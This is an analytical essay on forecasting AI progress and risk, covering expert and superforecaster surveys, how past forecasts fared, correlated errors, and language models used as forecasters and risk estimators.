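In the 2025 surveys, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and the four kinds of expert gave similar answers, so people's professions don't explain much of the disagreement. It was still very large. Asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. (These are seven famous mathematical problems, of which people had solved only one.)

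By spring 2026 the panel expected more from AI, though most participants had changed their forecasts only slightly in nine months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to that of electricity, a 24% chance that it would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans.

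Experts in the same survey were asked about AGI, defined as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date was 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives this century. Someone who held both median answers would give AGI a 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% probability of arriving by 2050, and a 50% probability of arriving by the late 2050s.

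### Conditional questions

The panel's 2025 questions mostly covered marginal probabilities, and its May and June 2026 questions also covered conditional ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Experts also expected reported American cybercrime losses in 2031 to be $46 billion after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress.

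Apart from questions about timing, the conditions in that survey concern the speed of AI progress, so it doesn't show how a war would change the chance that a government restricts an AI system. But conditions of this kind can capture many correlations with few credences, because the speed of progress affects many developments. It can serve the same purpose as the calm and turbulent worlds in the earlier example, where two credences per development were enough to produce a correlation in every pair. The forecaster would still have to add special links by hand, such as the one between a war and a chip collapse.

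### Two dates for nearly the same thing

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) show in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* how unreliable separate answers can be. In 2023 they asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task and when labour would be fully automated. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answers were 2047 and 2116.

Sarma and colleagues say that the second milestone also requires companies to use the machines. This could explain some delay, but 69 years is a long time for companies not to use machines that do everything better than people. The survey also told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. Any job is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

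A list with a deadline of 2080 that used the two medians would give the first development more than 50% and the second less than 50%, although the first nearly guarantees the second. Asking about the same milestone in a different way can also move the date by 10 to 15 years, and the two medians were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the survey one year before. It would help to show each person both questions together and ask what would still be missing between the two dates.

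### How the forecasts have fared

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), by a member of the panel, compares many forecasts with events up to October 2026. This table adds the panel's figures.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
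| Work assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by early May |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts: 10% by the end of 2027 | Apparently solved in September 2026 |

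Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Someone who expected the developments that leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the score had already reached 40% a year earlier.

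The comparison favours his conclusion in one respect, because early results reveal underestimates before overestimates. If AI passes a score in 2026 that experts expected in 2030, the forecast was clearly too low, but nobody will know whether a forecast for 2030 was too high until that year. Work assisted by AI is a fairer example, since the date has passed and the forecast could have proved too high or too low, but the error there was modest. The size of the FrontierMath error is still hard to dismiss, since only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% even by 2030.

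The forecasts for the Millennium problems are harder to judge. Some experts gave low numbers because the prize rules require two years of checking after publication, so they may have been forecasting when the prize would be awarded rather than when the problem would be solved. But Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have done so in September, and in November a mathematician used AI's help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is also a Millennium problem.

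Company leaders' most important forecasts cannot be checked yet. Several leaders expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, a timeline most of the panel rejected. Leaders know about unreleased systems, but they also have products to sell, and a good record of forecasting revenue and test scores is only limited evidence that they are right about when such AI will arrive.

### Many errors with one cause

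Five low guesses in a row would have a one in 32 chance if each error were independent and equally likely to be too low or too high, but these errors weren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the new trend, so many of his forecasts were too low for the same reason.

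Five such misses are therefore closer to one mistake than to five. They are also a reason to revise forecasts that haven't resolved yet. Suppose a forecaster has five AI developments on a list. Each has a 20% chance on the slower trend and an 80% chance on the faster one, and the two trends are equally likely, so each credence is 50%. If the first three developments happen, the probability of the faster trend rises to:

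0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98%

The probabilities of the other two developments should then rise from 50% to 79%. A forecaster who treats all five as independent would leave them at 50% and be surprised again. Asking more experts wouldn't have helped much, because they were all looking at the same ambiguous trend.

Not every credence on the list should be raised, though. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI's abilities well have a worse record on politics, culture and relations between countries. The correction should apply to developments that depend on what AI can do, and much less to wars and treaties. Laws are a mixed case. In its 2026 survey, the panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public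 release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension doesn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that governments may move sooner than many people expected.

### Language models against people

In 2024, language models were clearly worse forecasters than skilled people. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, on which expert forecasters beat the best model. Two years later, the best AI systems had caught up with superforecasters there. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and changed his mind. On 20 August 2026 a bot was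 leading a Metaculus tournament open to people and machines, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. (de Neufville works with the company behind another successful bot.)

People still have a small advantage in some comparisons. In the summer 2026 contest where ten professionals narrowly beat the ten best bots, Wilson also ranked everyone individually, and four professionals finished above every bot. Good forecasts also depend on choosing good models, not just on asking many of them. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points per question.

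These results mostly concern single events. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition meant. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind top superforecasters. A new test is due in a few months.

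### Do the answers fit together?

Another way to test a model doesn't require waiting for events. A researcher asks for the probabilities of A, of B, of "A and B" and of "A or B" in four separate conversations, so that the model can't adjust one answer to match another. The answers should satisfy:

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 40% for A, 30% for B, 35% for "A and B" and 50% for "A or B". The first two should add up to the same total as the last two, but the totals are 70% and 85%. The model also rates "A and B" as more likely than B, which is impossible. Paleka and colleagues built a large set of such tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), and found that models with more consistent answers also tended to be more accurate.

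But consistency is a weak test of whether a forecaster has the correlations between developments right, which matters for a list of them. Suppose a model always multiplies the probabilities of the war and the chip collapse, as if the two were independent. Its answers pass perfectly, because 20% + 25% = 5% + 40%, but the model has missed the connection between the war and the factories. So although failing the test shows that something is wrong, passing it is little evidence that the correlations are right.

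### Risk estimates from four models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began to publish forecasts made entirely by AI. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents the median answers of four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. A catastrophe here again means the death of at least 10% of the world's population.

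| | Panel's experts | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

Both columns pass an easy consistency check, since the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI never exceeds the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. For the later dates, the models' probabilities are two to three times as high as the experts', and no result in the next few years can show which group is closer. The probabilities also vary between models. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

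The models also make conditional forecasts. Each one predicts how capable the best AI will be in six months, then estimates the risks if AI turns out more or less capable than that. When each model assumed a level of capability that it gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving such probabilities legal force. Forecasting models with access to every leading laboratory's code and research notes would estimate the chance of a disaster if development continued, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation. This could warn a regulator before tests reveal a dangerous ability. But the forecasters would be built on frontier models, so a blind spot in those models could cause them to miss a danger at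 every laboratory at once.

### Cheap judgments and shared mistakes

The best argument for using language models is that expert estimates take a lot of time and effort to collect. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that simpler risk models often ignore how variables depend on one another, while models that include these dependencies need estimates that are hard to get from experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests language models as substitutes for expert panels, cites an assessment of nuclear plants that took several hundred experts and several years.

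At five or six questions a survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel would need more than 30 years to make the 2,162 conditional judgments for Kokotajlo's list. AI models could make them all within a day, for about $17,000 at the $8 that Alexander paid for one AI forecast. Alexander adds that a model could also give a probability to each of the 1,024 combinations of ten developments. A forecaster could then compare combinations that differ in only one development, which comes closer to showing what that development would cause. To find out whether this works, the institute is testing models on a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, which is impossible in the real world.

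The trouble is that a thousand cheap answers may contain the same mistake a thousand times. If each forecaster's typical error is σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of n forecasters is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors are typically 10 percentage points and uncorrelated, averaging four forecasts reduces the error to 5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging four reduces it only to 9.2 points, and averaging a thousand only to 8.9. Nobody knows the correlation for the institute's four models, and their very different answers for 2050 suggest that it is well below 1. But the models come from only two companies, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each searches the web before it answers, so they may all find the same articles, including the experts'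 forecasts.

Models also share a bias with people, which is more worrying for this subject. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. Replacing the expert panel with language models would therefore probably not remove the bias, which would then affect 2,162 conditional probabilities.

### What a team loses by outsourcing

Even if the models' probabilities were as good as anyone's, a team might learn more by producing some of its own. Sarma and colleagues think forecasting is valuable partly because the process brings scattered information together and clarifies how to prepare. A planner who has argued about why a war would make a chip collapse more likely, instead of just being given a figure of 60%, knows which number to change when a new chip factory opens in Arizona.

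This is a good reason to do part of the work, but not all of it, since a team that spent 36 hours on pairs would get sick of the list and learn little. The team could begin with the 20 or so pairs that matter most to its plans, and have each member write down an answer before seeing anyone else's. Models could answer all the pairs, including those 20. The team would then spend its meeting on the pairs where its answers and the models' are furthest apart. It can adopt a model's number if that number reflects a connection everyone on the team missed. If the number comes from a misreading of the condition, the model's other 2,142 answers may have similar errors.
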